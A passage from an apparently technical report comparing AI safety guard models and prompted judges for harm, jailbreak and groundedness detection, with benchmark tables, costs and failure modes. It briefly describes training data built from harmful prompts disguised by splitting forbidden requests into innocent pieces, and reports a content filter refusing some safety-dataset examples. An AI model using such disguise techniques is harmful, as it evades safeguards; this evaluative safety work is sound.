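| Question | Is the assistant's message harmful under this definition? Answer "Yes" or "No" |

To check the same answer for violence, the software inserts the definition of violence and replaces the document with the user's message. The weights stay the same. Each risk has its own combination of texts:

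| Risk | Text to judge | Accompanying text |
|---|---|---|
| Harm or jailbreaking in a prompt | User's message | None |
| Harm in an answer | Assistant's message | User's message |
| Context relevance | Retrieved document | User's message |
| Groundedness | Assistant's message | Retrieved document |
| Answer relevance | Assistant's message | User's message |

The groundedness prompt leaves out the user's question, so an answer such as "Yes, in July" is hard to check because the document alone doesn't show what "yes" refers to. MiniCheck has the same difficulty with sentences that depend on earlier ones.

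"Harmful" is also an odd word for a wrong screening date, and the model has to learn that the definition overrides the ordinary meaning. IBM had dropped this wording by version 4.1. With the template in IBM Research's *Granite Guardian 4.1 8B*, the model acts as a judge and decides whether the text meets a given criterion.

### From probabilities to a verdict

Granite Guardian's risk score, introduced earlier, weighs "yes" against "no" among the 20 most likely first tokens, ignoring capitals and spaces:

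P(risk) = S_yes / (S_yes + S_no)

S_yes is the total probability of the "yes" variants and S_no that of the "no" variants. Suppose the model produces these probabilities for a claim:

| First token | Probability |
|---|---|
| "No" | 0.42 |
| "Yes" | 0.40 |
| "yes" | 0.12 |
| "YES" | 0.02 |
| "no" | 0.01 |
| All others | 0.03 |

S_yes is 0.54 and S_no is 0.43, so the probability of risk is 0.54 / 0.97, or 0.56. A simpler rule that compared only "Yes" with "No" would give 0.40 / 0.82, or 0.49, just below the usual threshold of 0.5.

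Padhi and colleagues take the yes-or-no label from the first token the model generates, separately from the risk score. With these numbers, software that always picks the most likely token would print "No" beside a risk of 0.56. Such contradictions should be rare, because training puts most of the probability on one standard spelling. Even so, an operator who sets a threshold should apply it to the score and ignore the label.

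IBM's *What is Granite Guardian?* suggests reviewing content that scores between 0.4 and 0.7 and flagging or restricting anything from 0.8 to 1.0. Under these bands, the claim above would go to a reviewer. Although the same weights produce every score, a 0.8 for profanity may not be right as often as a 0.8 for groundedness, so operators would benefit from checking the bands separately for each risk.

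### Training data for harm and for groundedness

For their data on harm, Padhi and colleagues took opening messages from HH-RLHF, a set of conversations Anthropic assembled for safety training, and had three language models answer them. Three people independently labelled each of the 7,000 pairs of messages and answers as safe or unsafe and assigned a category, such as bias or violence. Their agreement was 0.89 for unethical behaviour in prompts but only 0.73 for jailbreaking, which suggests that people find attempted manipulation harder to recognise.

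An early version of Granite Guardian then scored about 11,000 more pairs. Padhi and colleagues sent the annotators 1,000 of these for which the model's "yes" and "no" scores were nearly equal. The annotators also labelled about 2,000 synthetic pairs, bringing the total they labelled to roughly 10,000.

To make the synthetic pairs, language models wrote harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as a question about how to smash a ball in tennis. They also wrote harmful prompts disguised with 24 strategies, such as splitting a forbidden request into innocent-looking pieces. The harmless prompts are as important as the harmful ones, because a detector that flagged prompts just for containing the word "smash" would irritate users.

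To create the groundedness data, a language model wrote several texts from each item in HotPotQA and SQuAD v2, question-answering datasets that contain questions, source texts and correct answers. In one example, the source describes Peggy Seeger, an American singer who has lived in Britain for over 30 years and was married to James Henry Miller. The question asks for the nationality of Miller's wife.

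| Text | Content | Use in training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | She is American | Acceptable answer |
| Incorrect answer | She is British | Groundedness risk |
| Irrelevant answer | She has lived in Britain for over 30 years | Answer relevance risk |
| Irrelevant question | What is the name of Peggy Seeger's father? | Context relevance risk |

A single source text thus provides examples for three risks, which saves work for a developer who wants to cover all three. The incorrect answer is also a realistic mistake because it uses a true detail from the source, as the wrong date in the *Eat* claim does.

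However, the data are less demanding than MiniCheck's. Most of the questions have short answers, so few of the claims combine several facts. The labels are also correct only if the language model wrote a wrong answer when told to, and Padhi and colleagues describe no human check of these answers. They added MNLI and SNLI, two entailment datasets made of sentence pairs. In the MiniCheck tests, training on entailment data alone had produced weak checkers.

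### Results on harmful content

A broad model would be a poor choice if covering the extra risks made it worse at detecting ordinary harmful content. Padhi and colleagues tested version 3.0 on public datasets of harmful prompts and answers, using only its general definition of harm. They compared it with Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma.

| Model | AUC | Harm caught at 10% false alarms | Harm caught at 1% false alarms |
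|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.0 8B | 0.871 | 67.6% | 29.0% |
| Llama Guard 2 8B | 0.841 | 66.0% | 23.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.826 | 64.8% | 32.0% |
| Granite Guardian 3.0 2B | 0.782 | 50.4% | 18.5% |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 0.772 | 39.9% | 19.1% |

Granite Guardian 8B had the highest AUC, but its lead depends on how many false alarms an operator can accept. At a false alarm rate of 1 percent, which is closer to what a busy public service would tolerate, Llama Guard 3 caught more than Granite Guardian did.

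The choice of test sets probably helped Granite Guardian too. Padhi and colleagues report AUCs for each of eight sets, and the 8B model came first on three: AegisSafetyTest, BeaverTails and SafeRLHF. At least one Llama Guard model did better on each of the other five. The three sets all contain prompts derived from HH-RLHF, which was also the source for Granite Guardian's human-labelled data. This could have helped even if none of the test items were in the training data, because the prompts would have been similar in style to those used in training.

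ShieldGemma's scores also depend on how it was tested. Padhi and colleagues gave it only its dangerous-content policy, one of four, although the test sets cover many kinds of harm. On ToxicChat, a set of real user messages, they report an F1 of 0.177 for the 27-billion-parameter version. Google's *Model Page* gives 0.729 for the same model and dataset, at the model's best-performing threshold.

Independent results are more favourable to IBM. Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre built GuardBench, a collection of 40 datasets, before IBM released Granite Guardian. According to IBM Research, IBM's four best models scored 85 or 86 percent on it, and the best model from Nvidia or Meta scored 82 percent.

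The competition has since improved. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of models that cover harm and jailbreaks only. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) covers gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that label text under whatever policy the user writes. The developers' own F1 scores are:

| Model | ToxicChat | OpenAI moderation set |
|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 4.1 8B | 0.78 | 0.83 |
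| Qwen3Guard 8B, permissive setting | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 0.80 | 0.83 |

Each developer ran its own tests, so differences of a few points may come from the set-up. Granite Guardian covers more risks than models that only detect harm, yet on these two datasets at least, it does not score far below them.

### Additions up to version 4.1

NVIDIA's *Granite Guardian 3.0 8B* dates the first release to October 2024. IBM Research's April 2026 page for version 4.1 compares that version with three earlier ones. The scores below come from runs without written reasoning.

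| Version | Harm (F1) | Faulty function calls (balanced accuracy) | User-written criteria (balanced accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.64 | not reported |
| 3.2 5B | 0.78 | 0.61 | not reported |
| 3.3 8B | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.458 |
| 4.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.844 |

A function call is an instruction that a model sends to other software. In IBM's example, a user asks for the first 15 comments on a video. The tool requires the video's number under the name "aweme_id", but the assistant sends it as "video_id", and Granite Guardian flags the call. A few lines of ordinary code could catch this error by comparing the names with the tool's definition. A model is more useful when the call is valid but wrong, such as a request for 50 comments when the user wanted 15.

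IBM made version 3.2 smaller by removing redundant layers from the 8-billion-parameter model. IBM Research reported that this made it 1.4 times faster with no loss of accuracy. The later figures show almost no loss on harm, but a drop of three points on function calls and a larger one on groundedness. A developer who compresses a broad model has to test every risk again, because a stable average on harm can hide losses on other risks.

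Version 3.3, which LLM Reference's *Granite Guardian 3.3 8B* dates to August 2025, introduced optional written reasoning. Reasoning greatly improved the small groundedness checkers of the previous section, but it did little for Granite Guardian. In version 4.1, it lowered the scores for harm and function calls by a point each and raised the groundedness score by less than half a point. The reasoning is mainly useful as an explanation of the verdict, but IBM Research warns that it may not reflect how the model reached that verdict.

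The largest change concerns criteria that users write themselves. An operator might write the criterion "the message contains personal information", and the model would then flag a message with a social security number. Padhi and colleagues had designed the first template to accept new definitions. IBM Research later tested this ability on IFEval, where the model checks whether an answer obeys several instructions, such as ending with a particular word. Version 3.3 scored 0.458, below the 0.5 expected from guessing, and version 4.1 scored 0.844.

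The result for version 3.3 weakens the argument that a broad model is easy to extend. The template accepted any definition and the model returned a confident-looking yes or no, but its verdicts on this test were useless. Version 4.1 did better because IBM trained it for such criteria. Its base model, Granite 4.1 8B, scored only 0.569 with a prompt alone.

Even the 0.844 may overstate the model's ability, since a simple program can check many of IFEval's rules. InfoBench includes looser requirements, such as that the places in a list are in the United States. Version 4.1 scored 0.706 against human labels on that test, up from 0.535. An operator who writes a new criterion still needs enough labelled examples to test whether it works, though fewer than are needed to train a detector.

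### Which safety models check groundedness

Developers often describe their safety models as comprehensive, but most of them mean comprehensive about harm. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* lists 14 categories for Llama Guard 4, from violent crimes to the abuse of code interpreters, and groundedness is not among them. The documents for the other models give a similar picture:

| Model | Risks covered | Groundedness |
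|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 4.1 | Harm, jailbreaks, three retrieval risks, function calls, user-written criteria | Yes, with published tests |
| Llama Guard 4 | 14 hazard categories | No |
| ShieldGemma | Sexual content, dangerous content, hate, harassment | No |
| ShieldGemma 2 | Safety of images | No |
| Qwen3Guard | Nine categories, including jailbreaks | No |
| OpenGuardrails | Harmful content, manipulation of the model, data leaks | No |
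| gpt-oss-safeguard | Any policy that the user writes | Possible, but no published test |

A few risk categories come close to covering hallucinations. Llama Guard 4 covers defamation, which Meta defines as verifiably false content that could injure a living person's reputation, and false information about how elections work. Qwen3Guard has a category for fabrications about governments and public figures. All of these concern whether a claim is true in the world. The models receive no source text to compare with the answer, so they would miss a wrong screening date or a dose miscopied from a leaflet.

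Newer models have mostly widened their coverage to risks other than hallucination. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) presents its model as defending against the full spectrum of risks, which it divides into harmful content, attacks on the model and leaks of sensitive data. *UniGuard* (2026) compares a model of 0.6 billion parameters with guards for conversations, written policies and the actions of AI agents. It converts all their labels to "safe" or "unsafe" to make the guards comparable, but an invented fact doesn't fit naturally under either label.

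An operator could try to add a groundedness check to some of these models. Meta allows users to rewrite Llama Guard's categories, and gpt-oss-safeguard accepts any policy, so a user could supply a document and a rule against unsupported claims. OpenAI reports no test of this. The hallucination section of its report measures how often gpt-oss-safeguard itself answers factual questions wrongly from memory, not how well it detects unsupported claims. Used this way, both models would be general models with a prompt, and their safety training might help or hurt.

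Granite Guardian is therefore the only model in the table with published groundedness scores. Any conclusion about whether covering more risks reduces accuracy on this task will depend heavily on one company's models and training data.

### How much one model saves

Several models can share one interface. Mozilla.ai maintains a software library that wraps many safety models. Its page *GraniteGuardian* describes one function that accepts a text, optional documents and optional tool definitions. According to another page, *gpt-oss-safeguard*, the library returns the same type of result for OpenAI's model. An operator could put MiniCheck behind a similar wrapper in an afternoon.

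Uniform outputs also allow mistakes. Granite Guardian returns "yes" when a text meets the criterion, and the library treats every "yes" as a violation. A user who writes the criterion "the answer has at most three sentences" would therefore reject exactly the answers that follow the rule. The criterion has to describe the fault, for example "the answer has more than three sentences".

A single model may still need several calls to check one exchange. Granite Guardian checks one criterion per call, so a full inspection takes at least six calls: harm and jailbreaking in the user's message, the relevance of the document, and harm, groundedness and relevance in the answer. Llama Guard 4 checks all its categories in one call and lists the ones that the text violates.

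Combining criteria in this way can be difficult. OpenAI gave gpt-oss-safeguard several policies at once and counted a response as correct only if every label was right. The larger version, with 120 billion parameters, succeeded on 46.3 percent of the texts. Accuracy on each policy can be much higher than this. With ten policies and independent errors, for example, 92.6 percent accuracy on each would give the same result. But separate calls let an operator set a threshold for each risk and see which one caused an alarm.

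The clearest saving from using one model is in memory, and the amount depends on which separate detectors it replaces. At two bytes per parameter, Granite Guardian's 8 billion parameters occupy 16 gigabytes. Five separate detectors of that size would need 80 gigabytes. MiniCheck-FT5 needs only about 1.5 gigabytes, so running it alongside an existing harm detector adds little memory.

IBM considers the main Granite Guardian models suitable for monitoring and spot checks at moderate cost and speed. For stricter cost and speed requirements, it offers a detector with 38 million parameters that covers only hate, abuse and profanity. OpenAI similarly uses small classifiers internally to select content for its slower reasoning model to examine. It also concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard.

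Language is another limitation. IBM trained and tested Granite Guardian only on English, although IBM Research reports good GuardBench results that include French, German, Italian and Spanish datasets. It gives no separate groundedness result for those languages. Qwen3Guard supports 119 languages and dialects but does not check groundedness, so a company that serves customers in Indonesian and French would have to run its own tests or use more than one model.

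## The case for prompting a large general model as the checker

Specialised checkers and broad risk models both depend on their developers to foresee the problem. For example, Granite Guardian did worse than guessing on user-written criteria until IBM trained a version for them. The argument for prompting a large general model is that it needs no such training. Deciding whether a document supports a claim is reading comprehension, which developers of large models already work to improve. An operator should therefore get a better checker by switching to a better model, without collecting any data, and only has to rewrite the prompt to handle a new kind of error.

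### How a prompted check runs

The operator writes an instruction that defines "supported", software adds the document and the claim, and the model returns a label that other software can read. Do Rosario and Atef told GPT-6 Astra to judge only from the evidence and to reject a claim if any important part was missing, contradicted, exaggerated, or wrong about a number or time. The model could answer only with one of two labels, so output averaged just 10 tokens per request, compared with 843 tokens of input.

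The instruction has to define what counts as an error for a general model, as training data does for a specialised checker, so small omissions can matter. Before publication, Do Rosario and Atef found that their instruction for the decision model Jev listed wrong names as grounds for rejection, while the one for Astra did not. Swapped names are a common error in the benchmark, so they added the missing item and ran Astra again.

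Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, tried three prompts on four sets of human-labelled summaries. One prompt gives the model a list of claims taken from the summary, and the other two give it the whole summary. The first of those two comes from Google DeepMind's *FACTS Grounding* (2024), a benchmark of long answers written from documents. These are the average balanced accuracies:

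| Model | List of claims | Whole summary, FACTS prompt | Whole summary, other prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.8 | 58.6 | 58.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 70.8 | 67.4 | 75.3 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 72.1 | 75.0 | 76.2 |
| GPT-4o | 73.0 | 76.6 | 77.4 |

Changing the whole-summary prompt changed Qwen2.5 72B's score by almost eight points and GPT-4o's by less than one. Google's researchers had found the FACTS prompt to be the best of several for GPT-4o, which may be why it worked less well for Qwen. A published score for a prompted judge therefore depends on both the model and the prompt.

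The small Llama model did much better when given a list of claims, while GPT-4o and o3-mini did better when given the whole summary. The prompts also differ in other ways, so splitting the summary into claims may not be the whole cause. But if a strong model can find one wrong detail in a paragraph without this splitting, its operator can check an answer in one call. That saves money, because checking ten sentences separately means sending the document ten times.

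Operators can also pay for more reasoning. On Do Rosario and Atef's 495 claims, a higher reasoning setting raised Astra's cost by a fifth and its score by 0.3 points, which is well within the noise. Astra was instructed not to write out its reasoning at either setting, so asking for written reasoning might improve the score.

Weak models are poor candidates for prompted checking. NVIDIA's *Hallucinations & Fact-Checking*, which documents a similar check, warns that performance depends strongly on how well the model follows the prompt. For models that don't follow it reliably, NVIDIA recommends a purpose-built checker such as AlignScore.

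### OpenAI's ready-made check

OpenAI's *Hallucination Detection* describes a prompted check in the company's Guardrails software, which screens a model's inputs and outputs. The operator uploads reference documents to a store at OpenAI, then chooses a model, a confidence threshold (OpenAI suggests starting at 0.7) and whether to receive reasons. For each answer, the checking model searches the store, compares the answer with the passages it finds, and returns a flag and a confidence between 0 and 1. With reasons turned on, it also lists the supported and unsupported statements and names the type of error. Turning reasons off cut the median delay by 40 percent on average, and OpenAI reports no loss of detection performance.

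OpenAI tested the check on 300 statements about 15 financial filings from Microsoft, Oracle and Ford. The filings contradicted or failed to support half the statements. The other half were either supported or contained nothing to check. Precision in this table is the share of flagged statements that were really unsupported, at a threshold that catches 90 percent of them:

| Model | AUC | Precision | Median delay | Delay at the 95th percentile |
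|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 0.934 | 81% | 23 s | 59 s |
| gpt-4.1-mini (default) | 0.876 | 79% | 7 s | 43 s |
| gpt-4.1 | 0.870 | 79% | 7 s | 33 s |
| gpt-5 | 0.854 | 69% | 34 s | 526 s |

gpt-5 was less accurate than its smaller version, which counts against the idea that a better general model makes a better checker. It was also slow, with one check in twenty taking almost nine minutes or longer. These delays include the search, and all four models date from 2025, so newer models may be much faster. A 2026 test of gpt-6-sol, described below, measured about two seconds per call without a search.

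Precision would be lower in most applications, because few have errors in half their statements. At these settings, gpt-4.1-mini must have flagged about 24 percent of the acceptable statements. If 10 statements in 100 were unsupported, it would catch 9 of them and wrongly flag about 22 of the other 90, so roughly 70 percent of its flags would be wrong.

The confidence score is also coarse. With gpt-4.1, precision was 78.5 percent whether the target was to catch 80, 90 or 95 percent of the unsupported statements. This probably means the model gave many statements the same confidence, so one threshold met all three targets. OpenAI advises raising the threshold to avoid borderline flags, but with scores this coarse, a small increase may change no verdicts or many at once.

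When OpenAI enlarged the store from 1 to 105 megabytes, the AUC of gpt-4.1-mini fell from 0.914 to 0.802, because the search returned more passages that were similar to the statement but irrelevant. If the model's output is malformed, the software reports the answer as not flagged, with a confidence of zero, so an operator worried about hallucinations should catch that error and run the check again.

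### Scores on LLM-AggreFact since 2024

LLM-AggreFact has the longest record of general models as checkers, though the tests have changed along the way:

| Model | Date of result | Test | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2024 | 10 datasets | 75.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2024 | 10 datasets | 74.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2025 comparison | 11 datasets | 74.8 |
| GPT-4o | 2025 comparison | 11 datasets | 75.9 |
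| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2025 comparison | 11 datasets | 77.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2025 comparison | 11 datasets | 77.6 |
| Unnamed frontier model | November 2026 | 2,992 test claims | 79.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | October 2026 | 495 development claims | 73.8 |

The 2025 figures are from *HalluGuard*. Its scores for Claude 3 Opus on the individual datasets show that the rise from 74.1 to 74.8 comes entirely from adding RAGTruth.

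Hobbs and Hinson tested the unnamed model, one of three that their fact-checking system uses. Their sample was slightly easier than the full benchmark, since the other two models scored 0.5 and 0.8 points higher on it. The unnamed model would therefore probably score about 79 on the full benchmark, roughly level with the best decision model (79.5) and about 1.5 points above Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B.

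Astra's apparent decline to 73.8 seems to be due to the sample. Jev scored 73.3 on the same 495 claims but 78.7 on the public leaderboard. If the sample lowered Astra's score by a similar amount, Astra would score about 79 on the leaderboard. This is a rough guess, because each model's confidence interval on this sample is almost ten points wide.

General models have therefore gained four or five points in about two and a half years without training for the task, but the gain is uneven. Compared with Claude 3 Opus, the unnamed model scored about 10 points higher on AggreFact-CNN, 9 on LFQA and 7 on RAGTruth. It gained only 1.5 points on ExpertQA, to 60.3, and nothing on FactCheck-GPT or the council meetings. A model that reads better should improve on all of these datasets, so some of the remaining errors may be in the labels, which a later section examines.

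Size alone did not explain the gain. In the 2025 comparison, Llama 3.1 scored 70.3 with 8 billion parameters, 75.1 with 70 billion and 74.4 with 405 billion. Qwen3-32B, a newer reasoning model, beat the largest Llama by three points.

The large models also miss fewer hallucinations than the cheaper models but raise more false alarms. On Hobbs and Hinson's sample, the frontier model caught 80 percent of the unsupported claims, while the two decision models caught 67 and 68 percent. However, it passed only 80 percent of the supported claims, while each decision model passed about 89 percent. Astra and Jev differed in the same way. Both comparisons favour the large model where missed hallucinations matter more than false alarms.

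### Changing the definition of an error

The promise that a new risk needs only a new prompt is testable. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, gave OpenAI's gpt-6-sol and five decision models the same definitions of five kinds of error, with 9,852 labelled items. Only one of the five is groundedness. These are the balanced accuracies:

| Kind of error | gpt-6-sol | Best decision model | Jev |
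|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts known facts | 81.6 | 78.9 | 75.0 |
| Fabricated or unverifiable fact | 82.1 | 82.7 | 80.7 |
| Not supported by the source | 82.7 | 82.7 | 82.5 |
| Contradicts itself | 77.1 | 73.3 | 69.0 |
| Breaks an instruction | 78.9 | 71.1 | 61.8 |

On groundedness, the large model was no better than models that cost a small fraction as much. Its advantage was that its scores changed less with the task, staying within six points of each other across the five definitions, while Jev's varied by 21. For an operator who needs to catch many kinds of error, this is better evidence for a large general model than any result on LLM-AggreFact. The scores near 80 are still too low for unattended use, and models with equal scores again made different errors. On groundedness, gpt-6-sol missed 6 percent of the hallucinations and wrongly flagged 29 percent of the acceptable answers, while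 Perplexity's decision model missed 32 percent and wrongly flagged 3 percent.

Operators can also combine definitions. Google DeepMind runs two checks on each answer in its benchmark. The first disqualifies answers that don't sufficiently address the request, and is meant to catch failures like the answer about the AFL season. The second tests whether the answer is grounded.

This freedom allows mistakes that a trained checker's fixed task rules out. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, studied 900 answers to general-knowledge questions, each with a short reference answer and human labels for factual errors. If the reference gives only a city and the answer adds the correct year, a judge told to reject whatever the reference does not support will reject the answer, although all of it is true.

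Replacing that instruction with one about factual errors brought the verdicts closer to the human labels for most combinations of judge and answering model. More capable judges did not reliably avoid the problem. Valjakka and colleagues recognise that groundedness checking needs the strict instruction. But an operator who borrowed a prompt from a benchmark of factual truth could get a checker that passes true statements missing from the source.

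### HHEM and FaithJudge

Vectara, a company that sells retrieval-augmented generation software, has used both kinds of checker. In 2023 it started a public leaderboard of how often language models hallucinate when they summarise an article. Its own specialised checker, HHEM, scores every summary, so the hallucination rates of 6.5 to 19.2 percent mentioned earlier come from HHEM, not from human readers.

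A small checker suits Vectara's work of scoring models for hallucinations because the volume is high and the task never changes. Vectara had scored over 130 models with HHEM by 2025, and the public version, HHEM-2.1-Open, has only 110 million parameters. But Tamber and colleagues, several of them from Vectara, found that existing detectors, including HHEM, agreed only modestly with human annotators. The detectors were particularly weak on FaithBench, which has 75 articles with ten model-written summaries each.

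Their alternative, FaithJudge, is a large general model with worked examples in its prompt. To judge a summary, the model receives the article and the other nine summaries of it. In those nine, human annotators have marked each hallucinated passage, identified the relevant part of the article, and classified the error as unwanted, benign (absent from the article but true) or questionable. For the main test, Tamber and colleagues kept only the summaries with unwanted errors and those with no errors.

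| Method | Balanced accuracy on FaithBench |
|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open, whole summary | 52.6 |
| HHEM-2.1-Open, claim by claim | 66.7 |
| o3-mini, no examples, three prompts | 63.3–68.8 |
| FaithJudge with GPT-4o | 79.5 |
| FaithJudge with o3-mini | 84.0 |

The comparison puts HHEM at a disadvantage because FaithBench chose articles on which detectors, including HHEM, disagreed. It is fairer to compare o3-mini with and without examples, which raised its score by at least 15 points. The benefit depended on the model. The examples raised Qwen2.5 7B from 57.9 to 71.9, but Llama 3.1 8B scored 60.8 with them and 60.9 with the best of the other prompts.

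FaithJudge's ranking of ten models was also closer to the human ranking than the HHEM leaderboard's was. Of the 45 possible pairs of models, FaithJudge ordered 6 differently from the human annotations, compared with 16 for the leaderboard. FaithJudge still missed 19 percent of the summaries with unwanted errors.

The method Tamber and colleagues tested has a large drawback: it needs human annotations of other summaries of the same article. These may help partly because models tend to make errors on the same passages, so the annotations nearly give the checker the answer. People can write them in advance for a benchmark with a fixed set of articles, but not for a document that a live system has just retrieved. Tamber and colleagues did not test whether annotated examples from other articles would help as much.

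Vectara kept HHEM when it rebuilt its main leaderboard in late 2025. It uses a commercial version, whose accuracy may differ from the public version's. The new leaderboard has 7,731 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens. With nine annotated summaries per article, FaithJudge would require almost 70,000 human annotations, which is probably reason enough not to use it there.

### Bias towards a model's own outputs

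If the same model writes an answer and checks it, it may be too lenient. Google DeepMind used three judges from different companies in 2024 to reduce this risk. Tamber and colleagues looked for the bias by having three models judge each other's answers, and their own, with the FaithJudge prompt. The table gives the number of responses, out of 511, that each judge counted as hallucinated:

| Writer | Judge: o3-mini | Judge: Gemini 2.0 Flash | Judge: Llama 4 Maverick |
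|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 52 | 31 | 71 |
| o3-mini | 64 | 29 | 94 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 105 | 72 | 110 |

No judge ranked itself higher than the others ranked it, and Gemini ranked itself second when both other judges ranked it first. The judges did differ in strictness, finding between 31 and 71 hallucinations in Gemini's responses. Three models are too few to rule out favouritism, and the human annotations in the prompt probably left less room for it than an instruction alone would. Using another company's model as the checker is an easy precaution.

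A panel of judges is a more expensive option. A majority vote of these three models beat o3-mini alone on three of four test sets, by 0.7 to 3.1 points, and lost by 1.6 points on the fourth. Agreement between judges is weaker evidence than it appears because they often fail on the same claims. Astra and Jev were both wrong on 66 of 495 claims, compared with about 22 expected if their errors were independent.

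### Cost, updates and privacy

The oldest objection to prompting a large general model is its cost per claim, and the best illustration was MiniCheck's 450-fold saving over GPT-4. In tests by Liu, Xue and colleagues, gpt-6-sol and Perplexity's decision model had equal balanced accuracy, but gpt-6-sol cost about $4.10 per thousand groundedness checks and Perplexity's model about 3 cents. Whether this difference matters depends on volume. A firm that checks a thousand answers a day would spend about four dollars a day on gpt-6-sol, and few would build a specialised system to save that. At ten million answers a day, the daily bill would be about $41,000.

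An operator can reduce costs by sending only some claims to the large model. Do Rosario and Atef simulated a system that kept Jev's confident verdicts and passed the rest to Astra. It scored 74.1 at $2.92 per thousand claims, compared with $8.93 for Astra alone. But sending the same share of claims at random worked just as well, so using Jev's confidence to choose them had no measurable benefit. The mixed system also let through 19 percent of the unsupported claims, compared with 14 percent for Astra alone.

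A less obvious problem is that providers can change or retire a hosted model, and its replacement may make different errors even if it is better overall. *DeepSciVerify* (2026) compared three models as judges of whether a paper's abstract supports a scientific claim. GPT-4 was the most balanced. The newer GPT-5.4 tended to withhold judgement when the evidence was even slightly incomplete, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to give a definite verdict. An operator who switched models without retesting could see the number of alarms change sharply even though the answers being checked had not changed. Fixing the model version delays this problem, and testing on a few hundred labelled claims from the operator's own application would reveal it.

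Providers also control what text their models will process. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that Claude refused 10.7 percent of the examples in one safety dataset because of the provider's content filter. Such refusals hardly matter for checking financial summaries, but they leave a serious gap if an operator wants the same model to check for harmful content.

Finally, a hosted judge has to receive the documents. OpenAI's check requires the operator to upload them in advance, and *HalluGuard* notes that financial firms often have to keep such systems on their own premises. Those firms can run a general model themselves, which also protects against unwanted updates. Qwen3-32B, which anyone can download, scored as well on LLM-AggreFact as the best specialised checker in the 2025 comparison, though it needs about 64 gigabytes of memory, compared with 8 for HalluGuard.

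## Whether covering many risks costs accuracy on factual consistency

An operator who needs to check for both groundedness and harm could use a single model if it judged claims as well as a specialised checker. IBM's Granite Guardian is the only broad risk model in the earlier comparison with published groundedness scores, so most of the direct evidence comes from IBM. Padhi and colleagues tested two sizes of version 3.0 against three models trained only for groundedness. The best specialised checker had a mean AUC of 0.873, compared with 0.854 for the larger Granite Guardian.

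### The gap on nine TRUE datasets

| Dataset | Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | Granite Guardian 8B | MiniCheck's lead | WeCheck 0.4B | ANLI-T5-11B | Granite Guardian 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM (summaries) | 0.817 | 0.719 | +0.098 | 0.830 | 0.779 | 0.712 |
| QAGS-XSum (summaries) | 0.907 | 0.836 | +0.071 | 0.814 | 0.838 | 0.768 |
| SummEval (summaries) | 0.851 | 0.822 | +0.029 | 0.798 | 0.805 | 0.779 |
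| FRANK (summaries) | 0.924 | 0.898 | +0.026 | 0.881 | 0.894 | 0.885 |
| QAGS-CNN/DM (summaries) | 0.882 | 0.890 | −0.008 | 0.826 | 0.821 | 0.753 |
| BEGIN (dialogue) | 0.806 | 0.781 | +0.025 | 0.864 | 0.826 | 0.710 |
| DialFact (dialogue) | 0.931 | 0.946 | −0.015 | 0.900 | 0.777 | 0.892 |
| Q² (dialogue) | 0.870 | 0.913 | −0.043 | 0.840 | 0.727 | 0.874 |
| PAWS (paraphrase) | 0.870 | 0.880 | −0.010 | 0.896 | 0.864 | 0.825 |
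| Mean | 0.873 | 0.854 | +0.019 | 0.850 | 0.815 | 0.800 |

Granite Guardian 8B came first on three datasets and second on three more. (Padhi and colleagues count four second places, but on QAGS-XSum ANLI-T5-11B was ahead of it by 0.002.)

Almost the whole gap between the two leading models, the specialised checker and the broad model, comes from one style of news summary. Their differences on the nine datasets add up to 0.173, of which MNBM contributes 0.098 and QAGS-XSum 0.071. Both datasets contain one-sentence summaries of news articles from a collection called XSum. On the other seven datasets, the average difference is less than 0.001.

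When results are grouped by task, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B leads by 0.043 on summaries and trails by about 0.01 on both dialogue and paraphrase. TRUE has more summarisation datasets than any other kind, which raises the specialised checker's average. Its lead would be 0.007 if the three tasks counted equally, and 0.004 if every example counted equally, because DialFact is far larger than QAGS-XSum. On this evidence, an operator checking short news summaries has reason to prefer the specialised checker, but one checking a chatbot's replies does not. IBM Research says that Granite Guardian can match specialised hallucination detectors, which is fair for dialogue but overstated for XSum.

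Covering many risks could still explain the weakness on XSum. A model has a limited number of parameters, and those that help it recognise profanity or jailbreaks may be unavailable for comparing a summary with an article. If so, a larger model should be less affected. Going from 2 to 8 billion parameters raised Granite Guardian's mean AUC by 0.054, but its score on MNBM rose by only 0.007. WeCheck, with a twentieth of the larger model's parameters, scored 0.830 on MNBM. A shortage of parameters therefore seems an unlikely cause.

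The training data are a more likely explanation. Granite Guardian learned groundedness mainly from short answers to questions and from pairs of sentences, neither of which looks much like a news summary. WeCheck's training labels came partly from SummaC and QuestEval, automatic measures built for summaries.

Neither size nor breadth correctly predicts the ranking of these five models. WeCheck's mean of 0.850 is nearly equal to that of Granite Guardian 8B, which is broader and has about twenty times as many parameters. This is weak evidence that a broad model needs more parameters to do the same work, because ANLI-T5-11B is as specialised as WeCheck and has more than 27 times as many parameters, yet scored 0.035 lower than WeCheck and 0.039 lower than Granite Guardian 8B.

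### Granite Guardian's groundedness from version 3.1 to 4.1

IBM Research has since published scores on LLM-AggreFact for four versions. The balanced accuracies below come from runs without written reasoning:

| Dataset | 3.1 8B | 3.2 5B | 3.3 8B | 4.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 53.2 | 50.8 | 66.9 | 59.8 |
| AggreFact-XSum | 57.0 | 53.0 | 73.8 | 76.3 |
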